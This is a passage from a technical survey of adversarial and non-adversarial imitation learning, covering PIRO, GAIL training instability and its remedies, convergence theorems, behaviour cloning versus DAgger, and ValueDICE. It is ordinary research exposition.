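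The last term is the highest total of reward and entropy that any policy can achieve under r_θ. Raising the likelihood therefore means finding a reward under which the expert's behaviour is closer to optimal. Chen, Zou and colleagues show that several non-adversarial methods, including IQ-Learn, maximise this likelihood or a regularised version of it.

Calculating ℓ for a new reward requires finding the optimal policy for that reward. An earlier method, maximum-likelihood IRL (ML-IRL), avoids much of this work by alternating a round of policy improvement with one gradient step on the reward. The gradient step raises the reward for the expert's actions and lowers it for the learner's, much as training a discriminator would. If the step is too large, the likelihood can fall.

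*Trust region reward optimisation* (TRRO) is meant to prevent this. It scores a new reward with the old policy, which gives an approximation ℓ_old that needs no further reinforcement learning. Chen, Zou and colleagues prove that

ℓ(θ_new) ≥ ℓ_old(θ_new) − C max |r_new − r_old|

where C depends on the discount factor, the number of actions and the largest possible reward. The two sides are equal if the reward stays the same. If the new reward maximises the right side, the likelihood can't fall below its previous value. This technique is called *minorisation–maximisation*, and TRPO, the policy optimiser in GAIL, uses the same kind of argument to improve a policy under a fixed reward. The guarantee assumes an exactly optimal policy in every round, a finite set of actions and bounded rewards.

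Even under these assumptions, the guarantee is vacuous. With two actions, rewards between −1 and 1, and γ = 0.99, C is about 1.1 billion. Changing each reward by at most ε changes the expert's discounted total by at most 100ε, and the learner's by the same amount, so ℓ_old can rise by at most 200ε, while the penalty is more than a billion times ε. The right side is therefore highest when the reward doesn't change.

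Other settings give the same result, because C always exceeds the largest possible gain per unit of change, 2/(1 − γ). A program that followed the theorem exactly would never change its initial reward, so the likelihood would never fall, but only because it stayed constant. Chen, Zou and colleagues acknowledge that C is often too large and makes the updates too small. A penalty on the square of the change could allow progress, since ℓ_old and ℓ have the same slope at the current reward.

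### PIRO

The practical algorithm, *proximal inverse reward optimisation* (PIRO), relaxes each part of the theory. It replaces C with an adjustable weight, which increases when the last reward update was larger than a target and decreases when it was smaller. It measures the change in reward on sampled state-action pairs instead of taking the maximum over all of them, and it runs a few rounds of SAC instead of finding the optimal policy. It also handles continuous actions, which the theorem excludes. PIRO therefore has no guarantee that the likelihood rises at each step, and the evidence for it is experimental.

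Chen, Zou and colleagues trained each method on one demonstration per locomotion task and averaged the results over five runs. The table shows each score as a percentage of the expert's. The last column gives Garg and colleagues' own results for IQ-Learn, also from one demonstration but with different experts.

| Task | GAIL | AIRL | IQ-Learn | ML-IRL | PIRO | IQ-Learn, original test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
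| Ant | 17 | 17 | 61 | 91 | 101 | 93 |
| Humanoid | 9 | 5 | 34 | 101 | 108 | 98 |
| Walker | 75 | 1 | 55 | 87 | 102 | 97 |
| Hopper | 97 | 0 | 94 | 91 | 93 | 100 |
| HalfCheetah | 11 | 18 | 31 | 97 | 103 | 100 |

PIRO matched or exceeded the expert on every task except Hopper, where GAIL did best. Its advantage over the other methods was larger on three mazes that a four-legged robot had to cross, where it reached 72%, 35% and 77% of the expert's score and no other method got above 34%. When a robot hand had to turn a pen, PIRO reached only 24% with ten demonstrations, though the next best method, cloning, reached 4%.

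The large leads over older methods are hard to interpret. IQ-Learn did far worse on four of the five locomotion tasks than it had in its original test, and AIRL barely learned on two of the five. Chen, Zou and colleagues kept the methods' original hyperparameters but standardised batch sizes and training steps, which may not have suited some of them.

The comparison with ML-IRL is more informative, because PIRO is essentially ML-IRL with controlled reward updates. PIRO was ahead on all five tasks, by 1.3 to 15.4 percentage points before rounding, but the control may not explain this lead. The listed settings for these tasks use one reward step per round. The penalty that controls the updates measures distance from the current reward. That distance is zero before the step, so the penalty gives the step no useful direction. If the settings are listed correctly, the improvement probably comes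 from other differences in implementation.

### Implicit and explicit rewards

The methods differ in what they need from the environment and in the reward they leave behind:

| Method | What it optimises | What it needs | Reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQ-Learn | Likelihood of the expert's actions, with a penalty on rewards | Recorded transitions, with practice optional | Implied by Q and the next state |
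| Arenz and Neumann | Reverse KL between occupancy measures | Practice, or recordings alone for O-NAIL | Log-odds plus the log of the policy |
| PIRO | Likelihood of the expert's actions, with limited reward updates | Demonstrations and practice | A separate network |

IQ-Learn's implicit reward is awkward to use. Calculating it for a state and action means averaging over next states, which requires the environment or a model of it. From a single transition, Q(s,a) − γV(s′) is only a noisy estimate when outcomes are random, as AVRIL's implied rewards were on the icy lane. The subtraction also magnifies errors. If an agent earns about 1 point per step and γ is 0.99, Q and V are both about 100, so a 1% error in each can shift the implied reward by about 2 points, twice the true reward. Away from the training data, nothing constrains Q, so the reward there is a guess. Garg and colleagues also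 acknowledge that the rewards depend on the environment's dynamics, which makes them hard to transfer to other environments.

An explicit reward network avoids the first of these problems, since it gives a reward for any state and action without needing the next state. Chen, Zou and colleagues chose one mainly because they expect it to work better when the dynamics change. To test this, they added wind to the LunarLander simulator and trained a new policy on PIRO's learned reward. The new policy usually landed safely but sometimes failed, and they report example flights instead of scores.

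A reward that can be calculated everywhere may still be inaccurate in places. PIRO trains its reward network only on state-action pairs from the expert and the learner, and AIRL's explicit reward in the maze was nearly useless for training a new agent. Using a separate network also doesn't automatically remove the dynamics from the reward, because a shaped reward gives the demonstrations the same likelihood as the original. PIRO's reward can easily be restricted to depend only on the state, as in AIRL, and Garg and colleagues give a modified objective that does much the same for IQ-Learn.

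The explicit reward also takes more computation. In Chen, Zou and colleagues' tests, a training round took 96 to 178 seconds for PIRO and 7 to 57 seconds for IQ-Learn. As a compromise, Garg and colleagues suggest training Q first and then fitting a reward network to it. This network would be easier to use, but any errors in Q would carry over to it.

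## How unstable is min-max training, and can it be repaired?

Chen, Zou and colleagues designed PIRO partly because they consider adversarial training unstable, and Chan and van der Schaar gave a similar reason for AVRIL. "Unstable" can mean at least four things. The two networks can circle the solution without reaching it. The classifier can become so accurate that its rewards no longer guide the policy. The reward can change faster than reinforcement learning can follow. Training can also converge to a policy other than the expert's. These problems have different causes, so a remedy for one may not help with another.

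### Circling the solution

*Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) reduces a GAN to two numbers, θ and ψ. All the real data lie at 0, the generator puts all its output at θ, and the discriminator is a straight line with slope ψ. In the simplest version, training adjusts θ to lower the product θψ and ψ to raise it. The only equilibrium is θ = ψ = 0, where the generator matches the data and the discriminator is flat.

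If both players update at the same time with step size h, then

θ ← θ − hψ  and  ψ ← ψ + hθ

Each update multiplies the distance from equilibrium, √(θ² + ψ²), by √(1 + h²). With h = 0.1, the distance grows by only half a percent per update, but after 100 updates it is 1.64 times its starting value. A smaller step slows the growth but can't reverse it.

GANs and GAIL usually alternate the two updates, so that ψ responds to the new θ. Starting from θ = 1 and ψ = 0, the distance from the solution then stays between 0.98 and 1.03 indefinitely, and the pair completes a circuit about every 63 rounds. Mescheder and colleagues explain that the pair never stops at the solution because the slope is steepest just as the generator reaches 0, which pushes the generator out on the other side. They found that giving the two players different learning rates doesn't help either.

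Damping helps. Subtracting a penalty of ½ψ² from the discriminator's objective changes its update to ψ ← ψ + h(θ − ψ). The distance to the equilibrium then falls from 1 to 0.008 in 100 steps, even with simultaneous updates.

Another possible remedy is to average each player's parameters over the course of training. Kodali, Abernethy and colleagues (2017), in *On Convergence and Stability of GANs*, point out that if the objective is convex for one player and concave for the other, these averages approach an equilibrium even when the current parameters cycle. Both players must use *no-regret* algorithms, meaning that in the long run neither does worse on average than with the best fixed choice. Neural networks break the convexity assumption. In that case, Kodali and colleagues expect training either to cycle or to settle at a poor local equilibrium, which they suspect causes mode collapse.

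The two-number game is an extreme case, because the real and generated data don't overlap until the generator is exactly right. Earlier work had proved that when both distributions have densities, training converges if it starts near the solution and takes small steps. In the example of the expert who goes left 80% of the time, the data overlap heavily because the learner also takes both actions. Any departure of D from one half therefore raises the discriminator's loss, which provides the damping. Demonstrations of a humanoid robot are closer to the extreme case, because they are a few thousand points in a space with hundreds of dimensions, and a flexible classifier can separate them from almost anything the learner does.

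### Penalising a steep classifier

Gradient penalties apply the same damping to neural networks. Instead of penalising a single slope, they penalise the gradient of the discriminator's output with respect to its input. Kodali and colleagues noticed that this gradient often becomes very steep around some real data points when a GAN's output collapses. Their method, DRAGAN, adds small random noise δ to the real data and penalises

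(‖∇D(x + δ)‖ − k)²

which pulls the steepness towards a chosen value k. In a small experiment on images of handwritten digits, a simpler penalty of this kind made the losses visibly steadier.

Mescheder and colleagues prove that convergence depends on k. Training converges locally, even without overlap, when the penalty pulls the gradient towards zero. DRAGAN and another popular penalty, WGAN-GP, pull it towards a non-zero value, and training with them doesn't converge in general. In the two-number game, a penalty with a target slope of 1 would keep pulling ψ away from its equilibrium at 0.

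Imitation experiments don't follow this distinction closely. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) trained more than 500,000 agents on ten control tasks while varying over 50 design choices. A target of 1 did slightly better than 0 in most environments, but 0 was clearly better on a hammering task with human demonstrations. Convergence close to the solution may matter less in practice than how quickly training gets near it.

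### A classifier that is too accurate

GAIL's reward, −log(1 − D), is nearly flat when D is close to zero. Suppose the discriminator gives one of the learner's actions a 0.1% chance of being the expert's and another a 0.2% chance. The second action's reward is only 0.001 higher, a difference that noise in the policy gradient would hide. With AIRL's log-odds reward, the difference would be 0.69. But changing the formula can't help if the discriminator gives all the learner's behaviour the same score.

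Peng, Kanazawa and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Discriminator Bottleneck*, limit how much information the classifier receives. An encoder like that of a variational autoencoder turns each state into a Gaussian distribution over codes, and the discriminator has to classify a code drawn from it. The training loss is

classification loss + w (E[KL(encoder's distribution ‖ standard Gaussian)] − I_c)

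The weight w rises when the average divergence exceeds the limit I_c and falls when it is below. This average is an upper bound on the information the code carries about the state. Telling two equally common classes apart without error takes one bit. Peng and colleagues set I_c to 0.5, which is 0.72 bits if the divergence uses natural logarithms, as is usual. At that limit, no classifier of the noisy codes could be right more than about 95% of the time.

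Tests of the method, VAIL, used a simulated humanoid with 34 degrees of freedom, which had to reproduce a single motion-capture clip of each skill. The table gives the average joint-angle error in radians over three training runs. The last column shows policies trained on a hand-designed reward.

| Skill | GAIL | GAIL with gradient penalty | VAIL | VAIL with gradient penalty | Hand-designed reward |
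|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backflip | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| Cartwheel | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Dance | 1.31 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Run | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Spin kick | 1.07 | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

The gradient penalty reduced GAIL's error by 16% to 40%, and the bottleneck reduced it by 24% to 69%. Adding ordinary noise to the discriminator's input helped less on most skills, and Peng and colleagues suggest that a network can learn to make such noise irrelevant. Keeping w fixed also worked less well. A small w gave the same results as GAIL, while a large one sped up early learning but led to a worse final policy.

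Part of the improvement over earlier work came from a new network design rather than the bottleneck. GAIL's error on the backflip was 1.33 with a design copied from an older paper. The new design alone reduced it to 0.74, and adding the bottleneck then reduced it by a smaller amount.

The bottleneck also helped AIRL. Without it, AIRL was too unstable to learn a meaningful reward in a maze with two internal walls, with or without a gradient penalty. New agents trained on that reward in a mirrored copy of the maze scored about 0, compared with 153 for the expert. With the bottleneck they averaged 74, though results varied widely between runs, and with both the bottleneck and the gradient penalty they averaged 157.

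### A reward that changes during learning

Small changes in the reward add up in the Q-values. With γ at 0.99, raising the reward at every step by 0.05 raises every Q-value by 5. Each discriminator update can therefore make the existing Q-value estimates wrong, even when the update improves the discriminator.

When Orsini and colleagues started GAIL from a cloned policy in their large study, as Ho and Ermon had suggested, the policy usually got worse at once because the untrained discriminator and Q-network were now guiding its updates. By the end of training, the initialisation had made very little difference on most tasks.

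Slowing down the discriminator helps. Without a regulariser that acts inside the discriminator network, the discriminator's best learning rate was 10⁻⁶, 100 to 300 times lower than the policy's. Orsini and colleagues interpret the low rate as a substitute for regularisation. It also keeps the reward nearly constant while the policy learns, and their experiments don't separate the two effects. The low rate is less likely to help by damping the cycling, since different learning rates didn't stop the cycling in the two-number game.

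They also found it best to train the discriminator on as much of the learner's past behaviour as possible. The discriminator then compares the expert's behaviour with that of a mixture of old and new policies, which changes more slowly than the latest policy.

This problem can also arise without an adversary. AVRIL's reward changes while its Q-network learns, and PIRO limits each reward update for much the same reason.

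### Policies without randomness

Algorithms such as TD3 learn a *deterministic* policy, which always takes the same action in a given state, apart from noise added for exploration. They can reuse old experience, so they need far less interaction with the environment than the original GAIL's methods. *Exploring Gradient Explosion in Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) combined GAIL with three such algorithms and trained each 11 times on three locomotion tasks. More than 36% of runs failed early and never recovered. Two versions with stochastic policies converged every time but took about ten times as long.

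Their explanation treats a deterministic policy as a Gaussian whose variance Σ shrinks to zero. They state that the gradient then grows without limit if the expert's action a differs from the policy's action h(s). The proof relies on the growth of the factor Σ⁻¹(a − h(s)), but the same formula multiplies it by the policy's probability density at a, which shrinks much faster. If the actions differ by 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.1, the product is about 0.0007. It tends to zero as the variance shrinks, so the theorem doesn't explain the failures.

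A simpler part of the account is more plausible. GAIL's reward grows without limit as the discriminator's output, D, approaches 1, and D came extremely close to 1 in several failed runs. When Wang, Zhu and colleagues capped the reward at 5, far fewer runs failed, and learning was still about ten times faster than with a random policy.

They also argue that AIRL's log-odds reward is safer than GAIL's because it exceeds any given cap over a smaller range of D. For a cap of 5, GAIL's reward exceeds it when D is above 0.99326 and AIRL's when D is above 0.99331, which is too small a difference to make AIRL's reward much safer.

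Orsini and colleagues found only small gains from capping GAIL's reward, and the algorithms with deterministic policies did about as well as SAC, whose policy is stochastic. However, their main scores wouldn't reveal occasional failures, because they are the 95th percentile of scores across the settings tried, which indicates how well a method works after some tuning.

### The entropy term and the displaced target

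Luo, Pearce and colleagues (2024), in *C-GAIL*, make a stronger accusation: GAIL can't converge to the expert's policy, even with unlimited data and perfectly flexible networks. They model training as a continuous flow that adjusts every D(s,a) and π(a|s) directly. Then they ask whether training would stay at the desired outcome, π = π_E and D = ½ everywhere, if it started there. The proof has three steps:

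1. The discriminator's gradient at each state-action pair is ρ_E/D − ρ_π/(1 − D). With equal occupancy measures and D = ½, it is zero, so the discriminator stays where it is.
2. The policy's gradient is proportional to the advantage of each action. The discriminator pays log 2 at every step whatever the policy does, so its reward cancels out of the advantage.
3. GAIL's entropy bonus, −λ log π(a|s), doesn't cancel. An action that leads to states where the expert acts more randomly earns larger bonuses later, so the policy shifts towards it.

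The published formula wrongly averages the bonus for the present action over all possible actions, although the present action is fixed. In the one-state example, every action leads to the same future states, so by this formula the expert's policy would not change. In fact, going left earns a bonus of 0.22λ and going right earns 1.61λ, which pushes the learner to go right more often. Correcting the error strengthens the theorem, because the policy can then drift even when every action leads to the same future states.

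But the theorem shows only that the rest point is displaced, not that training diverges. The displacement already follows from Ho and Ermon's objective when λ is above zero. With a perfect discriminator, the learner in the one-state example settles on going left 79.96% of the time if λ is 0.001, and 75.9% of the time if λ is 0.1. It could reach either value without oscillating. Luo and colleagues note that setting λ to zero removes the displacement. Ho and Ermon did so on every task except Reacher.

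### A controller for the discriminator

Luo and colleagues prefer to keep the entropy term because it encourages exploration and guards against overfitting. They borrow a remedy from control theory, which studies how to steer a changing system towards a chosen state. One added term cancels the drift in the policy, and another pulls the discriminator towards one half:

−k(D − ½)

The controlled system is provably *asymptotically stable*, meaning that it returns to the desired state from any nearby start. The proof covers only a simplified setting in which the distribution of environment states is fixed and the policy makes a single decision. It therefore leaves out the main difference between imitation and image generation, which is that a policy's earlier mistakes change the states it encounters later.

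Even in this setting, the linearised system is stable without the discriminator term. If k is set to zero and the policy term stays, the system still returns to the desired state, because the discriminator's own loss provides damping for any action the expert sometimes takes.

The practical method, C-GAIL, keeps only the discriminator term, because the policy term requires the expert's action probabilities, which the learner is trying to find. The discriminator term adds a penalty of (k/2)(D − ½)² to the discriminator's loss. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that this version has no guarantee. It also increases the displacement when λ is above zero. Holding the discriminator close to one half shrinks the differences in reward, so the learner has to stray further from the expert before those differences balance the entropy bonus. In the one-state example with a small λ, setting k to 1 moves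 the rest point about a quarter further from the expert.

C-GAIL nevertheless works well, presumably because it damps the discriminator. The main test added the penalty to DAC, a version of GAIL that reuses old experience. DAC uses TD3, which has no entropy bonus in its standard form, so there was probably no displacement to correct. Each method had four demonstrations and five training runs. The table shows the millions of gradient steps needed to reach 95% of the maximum return, and the final return with its standard deviation:

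| Task | Steps, DAC | Steps, with penalty | Return, DAC | Return, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.13 | 0.08 | 5,098 ± 63 | 5,102 ± 6 |
| Hopper | 0.51 | 0.06 | 3,521 ± 37 | 3,586 ± 9 |
| Reacher | 0.02 | 0.01 | −10.6 ± 5.6 | −8.6 ± 1.5 |
| Ant | 0.92 | 0.34 | 3,268 ± 1,301 | 4,239 ± 43 |
| Walker | 0.43 | 0.41 | 4,559 ± 303 | 5,913 ± 147 |

The penalty reduced the variation between runs on every task, by a factor of 30 on Ant. By the end of training, the Wasserstein distance between the learner's states and the expert's was less than half as large. Values of k from 0.1 to 10 all improved on plain GAIL, so the penalty needs little tuning.

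Results on Atari games were more mixed. Over ten runs, the average score on Hero rose from 13,943 to 23,913, compared with 27,814 for the expert. On Pong it rose only from −1.7 to 0.3, while the expert scored 21, and on Seaquest it fell slightly.

### From the classifier's output to a reward

The discriminator's log-odds, x, estimate the log ratio of the expert's visits to the learner's. A *reward-assignment function* turns x into the reward. GAIL uses log(1 + eˣ), and AIRL uses x. Ghasemipour and colleagues' FAIRL uses −x eˣ to minimise the forward KL divergence. Researchers derived all three from divergences between occupancy measures, without considering how easily a policy could learn from them.

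Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, searched for a better function automatically. A language model combined existing functions into new ones, written as code. The researchers trained a policy with each of 200 candidates on a simplified version of Space Invaders, and kept the candidates whose behaviour was closest to the expert's. The winner, which they call DAIL, was

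r(x) = ½ sigmoid(x) (tanh(x) + 1)

| Expert's visits divided by learner's | x | GAIL | AIRL | FAIRL | DAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | −2 | 0.13 | −2 | 0.27 | 0.002 |
| 0.37 | −1 | 0.31 | −1 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 2.7 | 1 | 1.31 | 1 | −2.72 | 0.64 |
| 7.4 | 2 | 2.13 | 2 | −14.8 | 0.86 |

DAIL's reward always lies between 0 and 1, so it can't explode as GAIL's can. It is also almost zero for behaviour that the expert rarely shows. Chirra and colleagues found that most of the learner's log-odds during training lay between −1 and 0, with a tail down to about −2 that corresponded to nearly random play. GAIL still gives some reward for such play, and they believe this makes its reward signal noisier. FAIRL did badly both in their study and in the one by Orsini and colleagues because its penalties grow exponentially where the learner should go more often.

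Compared with GAIL, DAIL reduced the Wasserstein distance to the expert by 20% and raised the return by 12.5% on the game used for the search. It also did better than the older functions on two other simplified Atari games. On five locomotion tasks, its average was higher than AIRL's but its median was slightly lower. DAIL doesn't correspond to a known divergence, so it has no theoretical guarantee. With a perfect discriminator, though, it gives every state-action pair the same reward once the learner matches the expert, so it doesn't push the learner away from the expert's behaviour.

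The advantage depends on which regulariser the discriminator uses. The next table shows average scores on the three games, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 1. *Weight decay* shrinks the network's weights during training, an *entropy bonus* rewards uncertain classifications, and *spectral normalisation* rescales each layer so that its output can't change faster than its input.

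| Discriminator regulariser | GAIL | DAIL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Weight decay | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Spectral normalisation | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.73 | 0.85 |

The main comparison between DAIL and GAIL used a gradient penalty, which lowered GAIL's score. GAIL without any regulariser did as well as DAIL with the penalty. DAIL's best result is still the highest in the table, but much of its lead over GAIL in the standard set-up comes from the penalty's effect on GAIL.

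### What the convergence theorems assume

Ho and Ermon proved that GAIL's objective has a saddle point, but not that training finds it. Minshuo Chen and colleagues proved in 2020 that GAIL converges to a *stationary point*, where the gradients vanish (summarised by Luo and colleagues). The policy at that point may be poor, or the entropy term may have shifted it.

Proofs of convergence to the expert need stronger assumptions. Qi Cai and colleagues (2019) studied the linear quadratic regulator, in which the next state is a linear function of the current state and action, and the cost is quadratic. Yufeng Zhang and colleagues (2020) allowed neural networks. According to Luo and colleagues, work in this group relies on a linear structure in the environment and on independent samples. The second assumption does not hold for a walking robot, whose consecutive states are far from independent.

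Ziwei Guan and colleagues (2021) assumed that the objective is strongly concave, meaning it curves downwards at no less than some minimum rate. In the two-number game, the payoff θψ is linear in ψ and training cycles, but subtracting ½ψ² makes the payoff strongly concave in ψ and training converges. With a neural-network discriminator, the objective isn't strongly concave in the discriminator's weights, and a gradient penalty only brings it closer to strong concavity. The theorems are therefore consistent with the remedies that work, but they don't guarantee convergence for the networks people train in practice.

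### After tuning

In the large study by Orsini and colleagues, spectral normalisation was the best regulariser overall. Gradient penalties, dropout (which switches off random parts of the network during training) and weight decay were close behind and about equally good, although only the first was designed for adversarial training. On the four easiest tasks (HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker and Ant), agents learned very well with no explicit regulariser. An earlier paper had concluded from a single configuration that gradient penalties were necessary on these tasks.

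Details that papers often treat as minor had large effects. Rescaling the inputs to a standard range could help or harm performance more than changing the reward function or the reinforcement-learning algorithm did. Where episodes could end early, GAIL's reward looked much better than the alternatives, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers represented the end of an episode as an explicit *absorbing state*, which the discriminator can also score. Much of the advantage had come from the reward's bias towards longer episodes rather than from imitation.

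On two tasks with a simulated hand, opening a door and hammering a nail, agents learning from human demonstrations needed more regularisation and smaller discriminators than agents learning from a program's demonstrations. GAIL's reward did better than AIRL's on the human data, whereas AIRL's was best on the rest. Orsini and colleagues suggest that the learner can't match human behaviour exactly, partly because people decided when to stop. Such a mismatch can make AIRL's divergence infinite, while GAIL's stays finite. This explanation is tentative because there were only two tasks with human data, but nearly all the other experiments in this field use demonstrations from programs.

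Min-max training is now mostly stable on the standard locomotion tasks. With C-GAIL's penalty, the standard deviation between runs was at most 2.5% of the return on four of the five tasks. Instability is still a problem on harder tasks. Pong remained far from solved with the same penalty, and no remedy discussed here has been shown to work everywhere. Spectral normalisation worked best in one study but performed very badly with GAIL in another.

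Adversarial methods also remain easy to set up badly. DAC scored 4,559 on Walker with four demonstrations in the tests by Luo and colleagues. In the 2025 comparison by Chen, Zou and colleagues, which used one demonstration and standardised training settings, it scored −3 on the same task. It still reached 91% of the expert's score on Hopper and 79% on HalfCheetah. The number of demonstrations may explain part of the gap on Walker. Methods without an adversary can have the same problem. IQ-Learn also did worse in the 2025 comparison than in its original tests, and AVRIL's sensitivity to λ suggests that it is easy to set up badly too.

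People who use imitation because they have no reward function can't use reward to tune hyperparameters either. Orsini and colleagues estimate that their scores correspond to trying about 13 random configurations and keeping the best, but they picked the best by the environment's true reward. Chirra and colleagues chose their reward function by the Wasserstein distance between the learner's behaviour and the demonstrations. This distance doesn't depend on the true reward and could also guide the choice of hyperparameters, but measuring it requires running every candidate policy in the environment.

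## Does the objective or access to the environment make the difference?

The usual comparison between adversarial and variational imitation changes both the objective and access to the environment. GAIL and AIRL train against a discriminator and interact with the environment, often for millions of steps. AVRIL infers a distribution over rewards and, like behaviour cloning, uses only recorded data. If GAIL performs better than AVRIL, the reason may be its interaction with the environment. Similarly, AVRIL may be easier to train because it skips reinforcement learning, not because it has no discriminator.

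Methods in the same row of the table differ only in their access to the environment, and methods in the same column differ mainly in their objective.

| What training optimises | Recorded data only | Practice in the environment as well |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of the expert's actions | Behaviour cloning | DAgger, which also needs an expert to label new states |
| Likelihood with a penalty on rewards | IQ-Learn, offline version | IQ-Learn, online version |
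| Approximate posterior over rewards | AVRIL, QVIRL | QVIRL with trial runs added |
| Min-max game over occupancy measures | ValueDICE, offline version | GAIL, AIRL, ValueDICE |

### How errors compound

The main theoretical argument for practice is that a cloned policy's errors compound. Suppose a policy's action differs from the expert's in a fraction ε of the states the expert visits, and a task lasts T steps, with at most 1 point lost at each. A run contains a mistake with probability at most Tε. One mistake can take the policy to states nobody demonstrated, where it may lose a point at every remaining step. In expectation, the policy therefore loses at most T²ε more points than the expert. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that this bound is tight, because in some problems the extra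 loss grows with the square of the task's length.

One of their examples is predicting a string of zeros and ones in which each output depends on the one before, so a wrong output makes the next one wrong, until a second error cancels the first. A model that errs 1% of the time when it reads the correct previous output should make 0.1 mistakes in 10 steps and 1 in 100. When it reads its own outputs instead, it makes 0.5 in 10 steps and 29 in 100.

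Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger as a remedy. The current policy runs, the expert labels each state it reached with the action the expert would have taken, and a new policy trains on all the labels collected so far. The performance gap between the learner and the expert then grows roughly as uTε, where ε is now the error rate on the learner's own states and u is the most that one mistake can add to the gap if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the gap grows only in proportion to T. On a cliff road, where one mistake is fatal, u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears.

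### When cloning avoids the quadratic growth

The classic bound takes the error rate ε as given. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) instead asked how many demonstrations cloning needs and found that the quadratic growth often disappears.

Suppose, for example, that the expert is one of 1,000 deterministic candidate policies and we have 100 complete demonstrations. A candidate that would depart from the expert somewhere in more than 10% of runs has a chance below 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003, of matching all 100 demonstrations. With 1,000 candidates, the chance that at least one such candidate matches them all is under 3%. So a policy that reproduces every demonstration almost certainly departs from the expert in at most 10% of runs, however long the runs are.

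This guarantee also holds when the learner is in control, because its run matches the expert's until the first mistake. If runs last 100 steps and each step is worth up to 1 point, the expected loss is at most 10 points. The classic argument assumes only that the error rate per step is at most 10%, which gives a bound of 1,000 points, ten times the most a whole run can be worth.

In this simple case, any loss function that reaches zero on the demonstrations will do. The log loss extends the argument to policies that output probabilities. As in the first section, minimising it is maximum likelihood over entire trajectories. Foster and colleagues measure the remaining error by the squared *Hellinger distance*, which sums the squared differences between the square roots of two sets of probabilities. With N candidate policies, n demonstrations and a largest possible total reward M, a cloned policy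 falls short of a deterministic expert by at most

8M log(2N/δ) / n

with probability at least 1 − δ. The length of the task enters only through M and N. If every step can earn a point, M equals T and the loss grows linearly, as it does for DAgger in favourable problems.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- The same policy must serve at every step, as nearly all neural-network policies do. With a separate policy for each step, log N grows with T and the quadratic growth returns.
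- One of the candidates must match the expert exactly. If the best candidate still errs at some fixed rate per step, the loss can again grow with T². *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) mentions a later estimator with a guarantee for this case, which measures the mismatch by Hellinger distance.
- The expert must be deterministic. For an expert who acts at random, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with T² when every step earns reward.

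Online learning doesn't remove the last problem. Foster and colleagues prove that no method, even one that can query the expert, improves on cloning's guarantees for every set of candidate policies. For deterministic experts, this holds even if the learner knows the dynamics and mistakes are easy to recover from.

Experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, Beamrider, confirmed the prediction. The imitator had the same network architecture as the expert, so an exact copy was possible, and its shortfall did not grow as episodes became longer. The experimenters had scaled rewards to the same total at every length, so a constant shortfall here corresponds to linear growth when every step earns its own reward. In a third task, closing a string of brackets in the right order, longer strings did lead to larger errors. This is consistent with the theory, because the expert network had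 to be more complex for longer strings. But it also means that the guarantee does not rule out growing errors when longer tasks are also harder.

### What practice adds

The theory covers the worst case over all problems, and practising in the environment can still help in particular ones. On the icy lane, for instance, cloning has no basis for choosing an action in the ditch. A learner that can practise will discover that going slow leads back to the road, and GAIL would reward it for returning to the expert's states. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) derives lower bounds that separate the benefit of demonstrations, which help the learner estimate the reward, from that of interaction, which helps it learn the dynamics.

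Foster and colleagues construct further cases in which online access helps greatly. In one, the expert's first move follows a very complicated random pattern, but a simple second move can correct any first move. An offline learner has to imitate the complicated pattern, whereas DAgger can get the first move wrong and learn the correction in only a few episodes. In another, a state that the expert never visits reveals which of two policies the expert is following. DAgger doesn't find this state, because finding it requires deliberate exploration. Foster and colleagues admit that these cases are somewhat contrived. The cases still suggest that online access is most useful when the learner can't copy the expert exactly but can repair its own mistakes.

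In some settings, such as intensive care, a policy cannot be allowed to practise in the environment. DAgger does not avoid this problem, because patients would have to be treated by a half-trained policy before a clinician could label the results.

If only recordings are available and only a policy is wanted, inferring a reward may be unnecessary. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) shows that every solution to its offline inverse problem also minimises the cloning loss, but not the other way round. The inverse problem is harder because its solutions must also satisfy the Bellman equation. This comparison is between ideal solutions, though, and with little data the Bellman constraint can act as a regulariser, as it seems to do in AVRIL.

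### ValueDICE: an adversarial game on recorded data

ValueDICE makes it possible to keep an adversarial objective while removing the practice. Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson (2019), in *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching*, start from the reverse KL divergence between occupancy measures, both normalised to sum to 1:

KL(ρ_π‖ρ_E) = max over x: E_π[x(s,a)] − log E_E[exp x(s,a)]

The best x is log(ρ_π/ρ_E), plus any constant, so it plays the part of a discriminator. The first term is the obstacle, because it averages over states that the learner visits. To remove it, they write x as a difference between successive values of another function, ν:

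x(s,a) = ν(s,a) − γ E[ν(s′,a′)]

where a′ comes from the learner's policy. Along the learner's trajectories, each value that one step subtracts cancels against the next step's, as in reward shaping, and only the value at the start remains. The objective becomes

min over π, max over ν: (1 − γ) E[ν(s₀,a₀)] − log E_E[exp(ν(s,a) − γ E[ν(s′,a′)])]

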